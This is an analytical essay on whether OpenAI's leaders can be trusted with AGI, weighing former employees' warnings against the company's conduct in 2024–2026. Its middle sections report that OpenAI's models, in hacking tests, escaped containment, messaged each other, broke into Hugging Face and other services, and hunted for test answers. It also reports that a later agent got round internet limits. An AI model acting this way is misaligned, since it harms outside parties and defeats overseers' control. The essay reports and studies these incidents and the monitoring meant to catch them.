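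A signature on an open letter is weaker evidence of lost confidence than a personal statement. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was one of the 13 people who signed the open letter of June 2024, but he wrote that he had nothing he wanted to warn about at his current or former employers. He wanted staff at every company to have the right to warn.

Joshua Achiam, who worked at OpenAI and also worried about AGI, called the letter "a serious error". He thought it would let safety staff disclose confidential information whenever they judged it right. He said the leaders of AI companies had long supported employees who discussed the risks in public, as long as they kept company secrets. Achiam had a job to protect, and Zvi Mowshowitz, who reproduces his account on thezvi, doubted that confidentiality was the only limit on what employees could say. But Achiam's view is useful evidence because he shared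 much of the critics' fear and still thought the leaders were fairly tolerant of public discussion.

### Interests and earlier beliefs

Some of the critics had something to gain. Leike went to Anthropic, though he published his reasons for leaving OpenAI before he joined. Markov already worked there when he signed his declaration against Altman in support of a lawsuit. Kokotajlo now runs a nonprofit that forecasts the effects of advanced AI, and it probably gets more attention when people share his fears. But as long as he held OpenAI equity, anything that damaged the company could have made him poorer.

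People's beliefs are harder to allow for than their financial interests. Some of the former employees had ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has come to worry about AI destroying humanity. Goldman contrasted them with the AI researchers Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun, who in 2024 thought the threat was overhyped and AGI still decades away. AI has since improved much faster than that timeline suggests, but the researchers could still be right that people exaggerate the danger.

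Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 70 per cent will find almost any release schedule reckless, while someone who puts it at 1 per cent could see the same decisions as normal business. A reader who agrees with the second person should give little weight to the word "irresponsible", but has no reason to ignore the facts. For example, whether OpenAI gave the Superalignment team the computing power it had promised doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of AI risk.

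Strong beliefs can also come from evidence. Kokotajlo once thought AGI might arrive in 2050, and he moved that date earlier after seeing how quickly AI was improving. It would be a mistake to discount everything he says because he is alarmed if some of his alarm came from what he saw at work.

### The staff letter of November 2023

The best evidence that OpenAI's staff trusted Altman seems to be the letter in which they threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned and he came back. Gizmodo counted 738 signatures, or 96 per cent of the staff, and another count was 745.

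Many of the employees who signed may have done so because they admired Altman, but they also had money at stake. OpenAI had been about to let employees sell shares in a deal, led by the investment firm Thrive Capital, that valued the company at $86 billion. Many stood to make millions. Thrive put the deal on hold after the firing and suggested it would go ahead only if Altman returned. In *Rose Chan Loui on OpenAI's gambit to ditch its nonprofit*, Chan Loui, a specialist in nonprofit law, says the staff wanted him back because "they all have an interest in the for-profit".

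The letter in which OpenAI employees threatened to leave after Sam Altman's firing is probably not a simple measure of their confidence in him. The directors had given no real explanation for the firing, so employees had little reason to side with them, and many feared that the company would fall apart. Microsoft had offered to hire them, so they risked little by threatening to leave. Colleagues also pressed people who hesitated to sign, as Leopold Aschenbrenner, who didn't sign, recalled. He agreed that the board should resign but objected that the letter didn't ask for an independent one to replace it.

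Sutskever and Murati both signed, even though Sutskever had just accused Altman of persistent lying and Murati had supplied most of the evidence. So people could sign without believing that Altman was honest.

If 98 per cent of employees who trusted Altman would sign such a letter, and 90 per cent of those who distrusted him would sign it anyway to save the company or their shares, we could learn little from the total about how many trusted him. These rates are invented for illustration.

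| Employees who distrust Altman | Employees who sign |
|---|---|
| None | 98% |
| One in five | 96% |
| Half | 94% |

The actual share of employees who signed, 96 per cent, would fit a company where one in five distrusted its chief executive, and is fairly close to what we would see if half did. If one in five did, learning that a particular employee had signed would raise the chance that she trusted Altman only from 80 to 81 per cent, while learning that she hadn't would lower it to 44 per cent. Refusing is more informative because it was harder, but Aschenbrenner's reasons show that an employee could refuse without opposing Altman. Some employees may also not have signed because they were on holiday.

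The letter that 738 OpenAI employees signed shows that nearly everyone there preferred Altman's return to the likely alternative, which was the end of OpenAI as they knew it. It doesn't show whether they trusted him to handle AGI well. Comparing their number with the handful who later criticised the company doesn't make sense either, because it was much safer to support Altman in public than to criticise the company. The four current OpenAI employees who signed the open letter of June 2024 all did so anonymously.

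### Sutskever's farewell

Six months after voting to fire Altman, Sutskever announced on 14 May 2024 that he was leaving OpenAI. He called the company's trajectory "nothing short of miraculous" and wrote that he was "confident that OpenAI will build AGI that is both safe and beneficial" under Altman, Brockman and Murati. His forecast was the opposite of Kokotajlo's, and he was far more senior.

Readers have disagreed about what Sutskever's statement on leaving meant. Hetzner (2024), in *OpenAI’s leadership shakeup continues*, thought it suggested that he was leaving for a personal project and not over safety. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, published in the same magazine, counted his departure among the exits over safety and did not mention what he had said.

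Apart from politeness or a change of mind, Sutskever may have wanted goodwill for the company he was about to start, or hesitated to harm a business in which he owned a large stake. A legal promise not to criticise OpenAI is a weaker explanation. OpenAI released former staff from their non-disparagement agreements except where the company had also promised not to criticise the employee, and Sutskever's agreement was reportedly one of these exceptions. Such an agreement can explain why he didn't criticise the company, but it didn't oblige him to say he was confident in it. He could have announced his departure without a forecast, as Leike did hours later.

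Sutskever's farewell praise seems more likely to reflect politeness than a change of mind, because he later testified that no new fact had changed the view of Altman he took in 2023. If so, he published a forecast about the safety of AGI that he may not have believed, and outsiders should give very little weight to praise in any executive's farewell. If he did mean it, one of the people who accused Altman most directly of lying still expected him to build AGI safely, which is just as awkward for Altman's critics.

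A departing employee's silence is no easier to interpret than praise. Leike's first announcement was just "I resigned", and outsiders spent three days trying to work out what he had left unsaid. thezvi collected their guesses. James Miller thought Leike must know that people would take the lack of courtesies to mean that OpenAI was on track to destroy the universe. Arthur Breitman expected a more mundane reason, that a change of priorities had left safety teams without enough staff or chips.

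Leike then explained why he had resigned, and Breitman had been nearly right. Leike complained about priorities and computing power and described no imminent disaster. Breitman had started from the most ordinary reason for the head of a research team to quit, which is a sensible way to interpret silence when there is no other evidence.

Former staff's silence means a little more since OpenAI dropped the non-disparagement clauses, because most of them are now free to criticise the company and few have. But many people don't want to be part of a public controversy, and their confidentiality terms still apply.

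### Questions for the next resignation

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 reached more people than any earlier one. Lichtenberg compares its 100 million views with 6.1 million for Leike's thread and about a million for Mrinank Sharma's farewell letter. He also describes what the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, in which a claim seems more plausible because people keep hearing it. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so the size of the audience is no reason to believe Coxon or to doubt him.

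1. What did it cost him to leave? Coxon gave up Anthropic shares that would have begun to vest two months later, so he was probably sincere. He gained a huge audience, but the response to earlier resignations gave him little reason to expect one.
2. What could he see? He heard how colleagues at both companies talked about the risks, but he hasn't described sitting in on decisions by Anthropic's leaders in his four months there.
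3. Has anyone with similar access and a different interest confirmed it? Joe Benton, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called his account "broadly accurate", and Hubinger and Marks supported much of it while keeping their jobs there. But all three work on AI safety and probably share many of Coxon's beliefs, so they count as fewer than three independent witnesses.
4. What remains for a reader who doesn't share his fears? His report that Anthropic's staff are frightened, and carry on because they trust their rivals even less, doesn't depend on whether the fear is justified. His judgment that neither company is acting responsibly does.
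5. Would he have said the same about trustworthy leaders? Largely, yes, since his main complaint was about the race.

A reader can therefore accept most of what Coxon says about the mood inside Anthropic, but should treat his prediction as one well-placed person's opinion. His statement gives almost no reason to think worse of Amodei's character.

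## Has OpenAI's conduct since 2024 borne out the doubts?

The predictions Kokotajlo and Saunders made about OpenAI in 2024 can now be checked against what has happened. Since then, the company has changed its ownership, reorganised its safety staff, lost control of some of its models during tests and twice stopped training its best ones.

Kokotajlo predicted that OpenAI would not behave responsibly as AGI approached. Evidence for this would include the company going ahead with a model after staff had seen signs of danger, or weakening employees who could block its decisions. The prediction would look less accurate if OpenAI's leaders voluntarily accepted a real delay or gave outsiders the means to verify their claims.

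Saunders made a narrower prediction, that the leaders would not decide responsibly "by themselves". If they behave well only after bad publicity or pressure from a regulator, Kokotajlo was too pessimistic and Saunders was right. So it matters whether OpenAI did each good thing without such pressure. It also matters whether outsiders can verify it and whether OpenAI had to give anything up, since even irresponsible leaders would do good things that required no sacrifice.

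### Is this already "around the time of AGI"?

OpenAI doesn't seem to think it has AGI yet. It planned to have an AI "research intern" by September 2026 and a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028, according to *OpenAI's September 2026 Deadline for an AI Research Intern*. The intern would run experiments, analyse data and make small discoveries without supervision. If OpenAI expects to wait until 2028 for a fully autonomous researcher, it presumably doesn't believe its systems already outperform people at most valuable work.

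But Kokotajlo's forecast was about the period "around" AGI, and in 2024 he gave even odds that AGI would arrive by 2027. OpenAI remarked in *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) that most people still thought of AI as chatbots and better search, although its systems could do far more. Constantin (2026) reported in *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research* that by September 2026 OpenAI's researchers were getting 3.1 days of work from AI agents for every day they worked themselves. The median researcher had used coding agents modestly in January, but by mid-August was using more than $600 worth a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the heaviest-using tenth were using more than $7,000 worth.

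These figures show AI doing a growing share of the work of building AI, as one would expect shortly before AGI. But they measure how much the agents run, so they don't prove that the research goes three or four times as fast. The second half of 2026 is probably within the period Kokotajlo meant, though perhaps near its start, so OpenAI's conduct in these months is an early test of his forecast. The company could still do better or worse later.

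### The nonprofit keeps control

In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. The nonprofit would have kept shares but lost control of the company. OpenAI's reason was that it needed far more capital than it had once expected, and investors at that scale wanted ordinary shares.

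The twelve former employees who backed Musk's lawsuit in April 2025 objected to this plan. On 5 May, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI dropped the part that would have ended the nonprofit's control. It completed the rest of the plan in October 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept the right to appoint the corporation's directors and took a stake of about 26 per cent. The attorneys general also got OpenAI to agree that the Foundation's safety committee could stop a model's release.

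The OpenAI Foundation formally controls the company, which Tech Brew left out when it wrote, in its summary of The New Yorker's investigation, that OpenAI had "become a for-profit entity". That control may mean little, because the Foundation's board and the company's had nearly the same members when the change took effect. OpenAI has also removed the cap on what investors could earn, and insiders told The New Yorker that the charter no longer guides the company's behaviour.

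This episode fits Saunders's prediction better than Kokotajlo's. OpenAI's leaders proposed ending the arrangement that had helped hold them to their promises, but kept it when officials with power over the deal took an interest.

### Safety moves under research

After disbanding its Superalignment team, OpenAI closed two more teams that did related work. The AGI Readiness team, which advised on how prepared the company and the world were for AGI, ended in October 2024 when its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned. In February 2026, OpenAI closed the Mission Alignment team, moved its seven employees to other teams and made its leader, Joshua Achiam, "chief futurist", as Platformer reported in *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. The company called this a routine reorganisation.

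OpenAI created Mission Alignment, a later and smaller team than Superalignment, to promote the company's stated mission rather than to continue Superalignment's research. The Next Web, in *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*, described Mission Alignment as Superalignment's successor, which makes Mission Alignment's closure sound like a bigger loss than it was.

In July 2026 OpenAI reorganised much more of its safety work. Johannes Heidecke, head of safety systems for two years, was leaving. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff that the safety teams would now report to Mia Glaese, vice-president of research and safety. Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems under her. Chen wrote that safety work should be "integrated with frontier-model development" and influence launch decisions earlier and more directly. Critics objected that a safety team inside research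 is less independent and has less power to block a product.

Chen and the critics could both be right. Someone who helps plan a model can prevent problems that an inspector would find only at the end, but she may also hesitate to ask for a delay if her boss is also responsible for research results. Outsiders would learn more from an example of Glaese or Jain holding back a launch against the researchers' wishes than from the organisation chart.

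Chen also told Wired, as quoted by Gizmodo, that safety had become harder to coordinate because "we are training models at a much faster cadence" and release cycles had become much shorter. This confirmed part of Kokotajlo's 2024 complaint that OpenAI was rushing forward. Gizmodo found no direct evidence that the company had reorganised to cut safety procedures and ship faster. Achiam, who had once defended the leaders' tolerance of critics, resigned a few days before the news about Heidecke, but neither departure by itself shows lost confidence in the leaders.

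Altman has done little to reassure people worried by these changes. According to Tech Brew, he told The New Yorker that he doesn't feel in tune with much of traditional AI safety work, but that OpenAI would still run "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects". This answer would probably not have changed Leike's mind, since he had complained about priorities, though a chief executive can dislike a field's style and still fund its work.

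### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI had deliberately weakened the models' safeguards so that the tests would show their full ability, and had tried to keep the models off the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models found a way onto the internet, shared their discoveries with one another and searched other companies' systems for the answers to their tests. Fortune reported in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) that the models also hacked four other services.

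The warnings that OpenAI missed matter most for judging its leaders. Axios covered them in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In late May a team at OpenAI noticed an agent exchanging messages with others and reaching the internet without permission. In early July the models' activity caused an outage, and security staff closed one route and rebuilt the affected service. The people leading that response didn't know how much the agents had been communicating, and the tests resumed. OpenAI didn't connect its models to the attack on Hugging Face until 20 July, about seven weeks after the team noticed the agent.

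OpenAI already had monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. It used them on many training runs and on most of its internal coding work, which it considered the riskiest, but not on these tests. It later concluded that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. It also found that the models' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and controls it uses for ChatGPT, which it had left off in these tests.

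The tests made matters worse because 198 of the 898 tasks were ones that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Ninety-three per cent of the tasks the agents discussed with one another came from this group. The models rarely gave up, and OpenAI has since begun training them to stop safely when a task looks impossible.

Leike had listed monitoring and security among the subjects OpenAI was neglecting, and Saunders had doubted that its improvements would be ready in time. The break-in supports both of them, although Saunders was thinking of people stealing a model, not a model getting out. It is less clear that it supports Kokotajlo, because nobody has shown that a senior executive read the May observation and ordered the tests to continue. The information didn't reach the people who needed it, and leaders are responsible for that too, but it's a different failing from recklessness. Anthropic's models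 also got into outside systems during tests, so the pace of the industry may be part of the cause.

OpenAI was fairly open about the incident afterwards. Hugging Face had announced the attack on 16 July, so OpenAI could hardly have kept its own part secret for long, but it went public the day after making the connection. A week later it still had many questions to answer, according to The Stack's *OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face affected two other enterprise tech companies*. OpenAI published a full report on 26 August, after checking its findings with the security company CrowdStrike. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risk, published their own investigation of the models' behaviour. Outsiders can give more weight to OpenAI's admission that staff had seen signs in May because it was against the company's interest.

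### Two pauses and two launches

OpenAI's response is easier to judge beside what it was building and selling at the time.

- 7 August 2026: OpenAI decides that Astra, its next model, may have "Critical" hacking ability, the top level in its safety policy.
- 18 August: it announces a two-week pause in some training.
- 28 August: it begins training a model significantly more powerful than Astra.
- 3 September: it releases GPT-6 Astra.
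- 20 September: it pauses training and evaluation of its most capable models.
- 1 October: that pause ends.
- 5 November: it releases GPT-6 Cyber, a model for cybersecurity work.

In August, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a stage in which a model learns by trial and error, for two weeks on the newest models it intended to release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites the Hugging Face incident and the evidence about Astra as the reasons. The company kept its largest planned run on hold after the two weeks ended.

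OpenAI was partly following a rule it had already made. Its *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development for a model that reaches the Critical level. Saunders had pressed for a firm commitment at this level, and OpenAI deserves credit for now attaching consequences to it. But the company's leaders, overseen by a board committee, can still overrule their safety advisers.

OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research" without giving a figure for either. Fortune reported that smaller training runs and work on products continued. The most concrete lasting burden is the new monitoring, which OpenAI estimated needs roughly a fifth as much computing power as the work it monitors. A company that only wanted good publicity would probably have chosen something less demanding.

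It is harder to tell whether the pause delayed Astra. OpenAI released it 27 days after deciding it might be Critical. Customers waited about three weeks longer if the company had meant to launch in mid-August, but they may not have waited at all if it had always planned to launch in early September. OpenAI's schedule from before the break-in would show which date it had planned.

Starting to train a new model on 28 August looks worse, because OpenAI had written two days earlier that its largest run was still on hold. The two don't necessarily conflict, since the August pause covered only reinforcement learning, which usually starts after pretraining. Nolan reported both the pauses and the new model, and thought the companies were struggling to balance safety against winning developers before their stock market listings.

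The safeguards OpenAI added in August weren't enough. In September an agent in a training run got round the company's internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot service, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). The Chinese news site 凤凰网, relaying TechCrunch, reported in *Anthropic之后，OpenAI也呼吁给AI发展“踩刹车”* (2026) that users' images leaked as a result, and that in other incidents models accessed government websites without permission. This time OpenAI stopped evaluations and tool use as well as training.

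Two pauses in two months are more than Kokotajlo's 2024 statements would lead one to expect. But OpenAI had selfish reasons to look careful, because 42 state attorneys general were investigating it and it had confidentially filed to go public. A pause before any accident would be better evidence of responsible leadership, and Anthropic says its own six-week delay to a new model didn't follow a safety incident. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that Altman and Brockman have since said the September pause hurt OpenAI competitively. That is plausible for a company in a race, but outsiders can't measure the harm.

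### The containment rules

OpenAI announced in October that frontier models would no longer have internet access during training, as the journalist Ian Carlos Campbell (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. On 18 November, OpenAI described the whole system in *Managing frontier AI risk*, with separate rules for research, internal use and public release. A model needs a review before moving from one stage to the next. OpenAI's strongest models continually test the barriers for weaknesses.

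The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reports in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) that work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model in training has reached the internet. A person can also order a research job to halt, and the model's output then stops within 35 seconds. The manual stop is a useful improvement, but it wouldn't have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face by itself, because nobody gave such an order for seven weeks. The automatic stop would have helped more, as would a rule from August that staff who receive the most serious kind of alert should pause the work unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

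The company also wants to write safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Aviation and nuclear power already depend on them. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the September pause, OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases "an aspirational north star", because nobody knows how to make them as rigorous for AI as they are for aircraft.

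Saunders had asked for third-party testing and an independent oversight body. Outsiders would still have to trust OpenAI's leaders if the company wrote and judged its own safety case and kept it private. But some of the company's safety practices are no longer purely voluntary. In May 2026, it published a framework explaining how these practices fit California's law on frontier AI and the European Union's code of practice (OpenAI, 2026).

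Five weeks after the September pause ended, OpenAI presented GPT-6 Cyber on its *Safety* page as an advance in "aligned cybersecurity agents". OpenAI had given a general justification in October in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, arguing that defenders have a short period in which advanced AI can give them an advantage. Whether it was responsible for OpenAI to release a specialized hacking model so soon after losing control of one depends largely on who gets access and how well the safeguards work.

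### The chief scientist asks for a slowdown

Jakub Pachocki, who succeeded Sutskever as chief scientist, wrote in an essay on 6 September that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to go on scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry had shared safety standards. Altman called the essay important. Pachocki had also signed the July letter asking for ways to pace AI development. He runs OpenAI's research, so he is one of the leaders whose judgment the critics doubted.

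His essay appeared three days after the release of Astra. On the same day, OpenAI published figures on how much work its agents were doing, which Constantin thought counted against the slowdown he wanted. Nolan reported that Pachocki also believes people will need more powerful AI to make later AI safe, and that belief gives a sincere person a reason to keep developing AI.

He wanted binding rules for all companies as well as voluntary restraint. Calling for such rules places no limits on OpenAI until someone writes them. In a policy statement that month, OpenAI promised to advocate international approaches to deciding when development should slow or stop. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* reported that in October the company promised concrete proposals on pacing "soon", and Altman took employees through three ideas that the industry had discussed. The article predicted that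 the companies would find it difficult to agree.

At the end of November, Altman and Brockman proposed a limit on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, to be raised as confidence in safety grew. Companies would have to prove at each threshold that their safeguards were good enough. 凤凰网 noted that the proposal was less specific than Anthropic's and didn't mention government intervention. One suggested yardstick was perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Pachocki admitted that perplexity is hard to compare between companies, and OpenAI calculated its published scores on its own private code, so outsiders can't check them.

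In 2024 Saunders and Kokotajlo accused Altman of calling for regulation and then opposing it once it was proposed. If he supported a specific bill that limited OpenAI's own training, that would be good evidence that they had misjudged him or that he had changed.

### Which acts pass the tests?

| Act | Did OpenAI choose it freely? | What did it cost? | Can outsiders check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Releasing former staff from non-disparagement agreements, 2024 | Only after Vox exposed them | Little money, but more criticism | Yes; former staff received the notices |
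| Leaving the nonprofit in control, 2025 | No; it needed two attorneys general on its side | Some freedom from oversight | The legal terms, yes; how the board behaves, no |
| Closing Mission Alignment and placing safety under research, 2026 | Yes | Possibly some independent advice | The structure, yes; its effect, no |
| Reporting on the Hugging Face break-in | Partly; the victim had already announced it | Embarrassment | Largely, through the separate investigation |
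| August pause | Yes, but after an accident and under its own policy | Two weeks of some training, and lasting monitoring costs | Hardly |
| September pause | Yes, but after further incidents | About eleven days of its most advanced work | Hardly |
| Offline training and the 35-second stop | Yes, after the same incidents | Probably slower research | No |
| Safety cases | Yes | Staff time so far | Only if OpenAI publishes them |
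| Pachocki's call to slow down | Yes | Nothing yet | His words, yes; a slowdown, no |

None of the acts in OpenAI's favour passes all three tests. Those that required the most sacrifice followed accidents and are hard to check, and the easiest to check came after outside pressure. This is close to what Saunders predicted. Kokotajlo's forecast looks less accurate so far, because leaders who didn't care about the danger would probably not have stopped their most advanced work twice or admitted that staff had seen warning signs. But OpenAI also released Astra less than a month after deciding that it might be Critical, and the forecast could still turn out to be right.

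### Have the critics changed their minds?

Kokotajlo, Saunders and Steven Adler signed the 2025 brief opposing OpenAI's plan to end the nonprofit's control, so a year after the resignations they still didn't want the company's executives to have more freedom. Leike did not sign it. He was working for a competitor, but Markov was too, and he signed.

In April 2025 Kokotajlo and several co-authors also published *AI 2027*, a fictional account of a leading AI company approaching superintelligence. The company finds evidence that its model is working against it, and a small committee must decide whether to continue. The story has two endings, one in which the company continues and another in which it slows down. Kokotajlo evidently still worried about leaving such a decision to a few people, but he didn't treat the wrong choice as inevitable.

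In an October 2025 essay for The New York Times, Adler questioned OpenAI's assurance that it had dealt with the harm ChatGPT was doing to some users' mental health, and asked the company to show its evidence. These statements all came before the summer of 2026, so they don't show what the former staff think of the break-in or the pauses.

In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers who had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, Forlini (2026) reported in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*. The company accused them of a "breach of trust", and they accused it of putting corporate interests before safety, according to ABC News's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The researchers answered the allegations in a public letter, and OpenAI replied with a memo to staff and a public statement.

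If the three researchers had mishandled confidential information for reasons unrelated to safety, OpenAI may have had a good case for dismissing them. If it dismissed them for insisting on findings its leaders didn't want to hear, that would be stronger evidence for the doubts of 2024 than any team closure, because the signatories of the June 2024 letter asked companies not to retaliate against people who raise concerns about risk. The researchers' messages to their managers before the dismissals would help show why OpenAI dismissed them.
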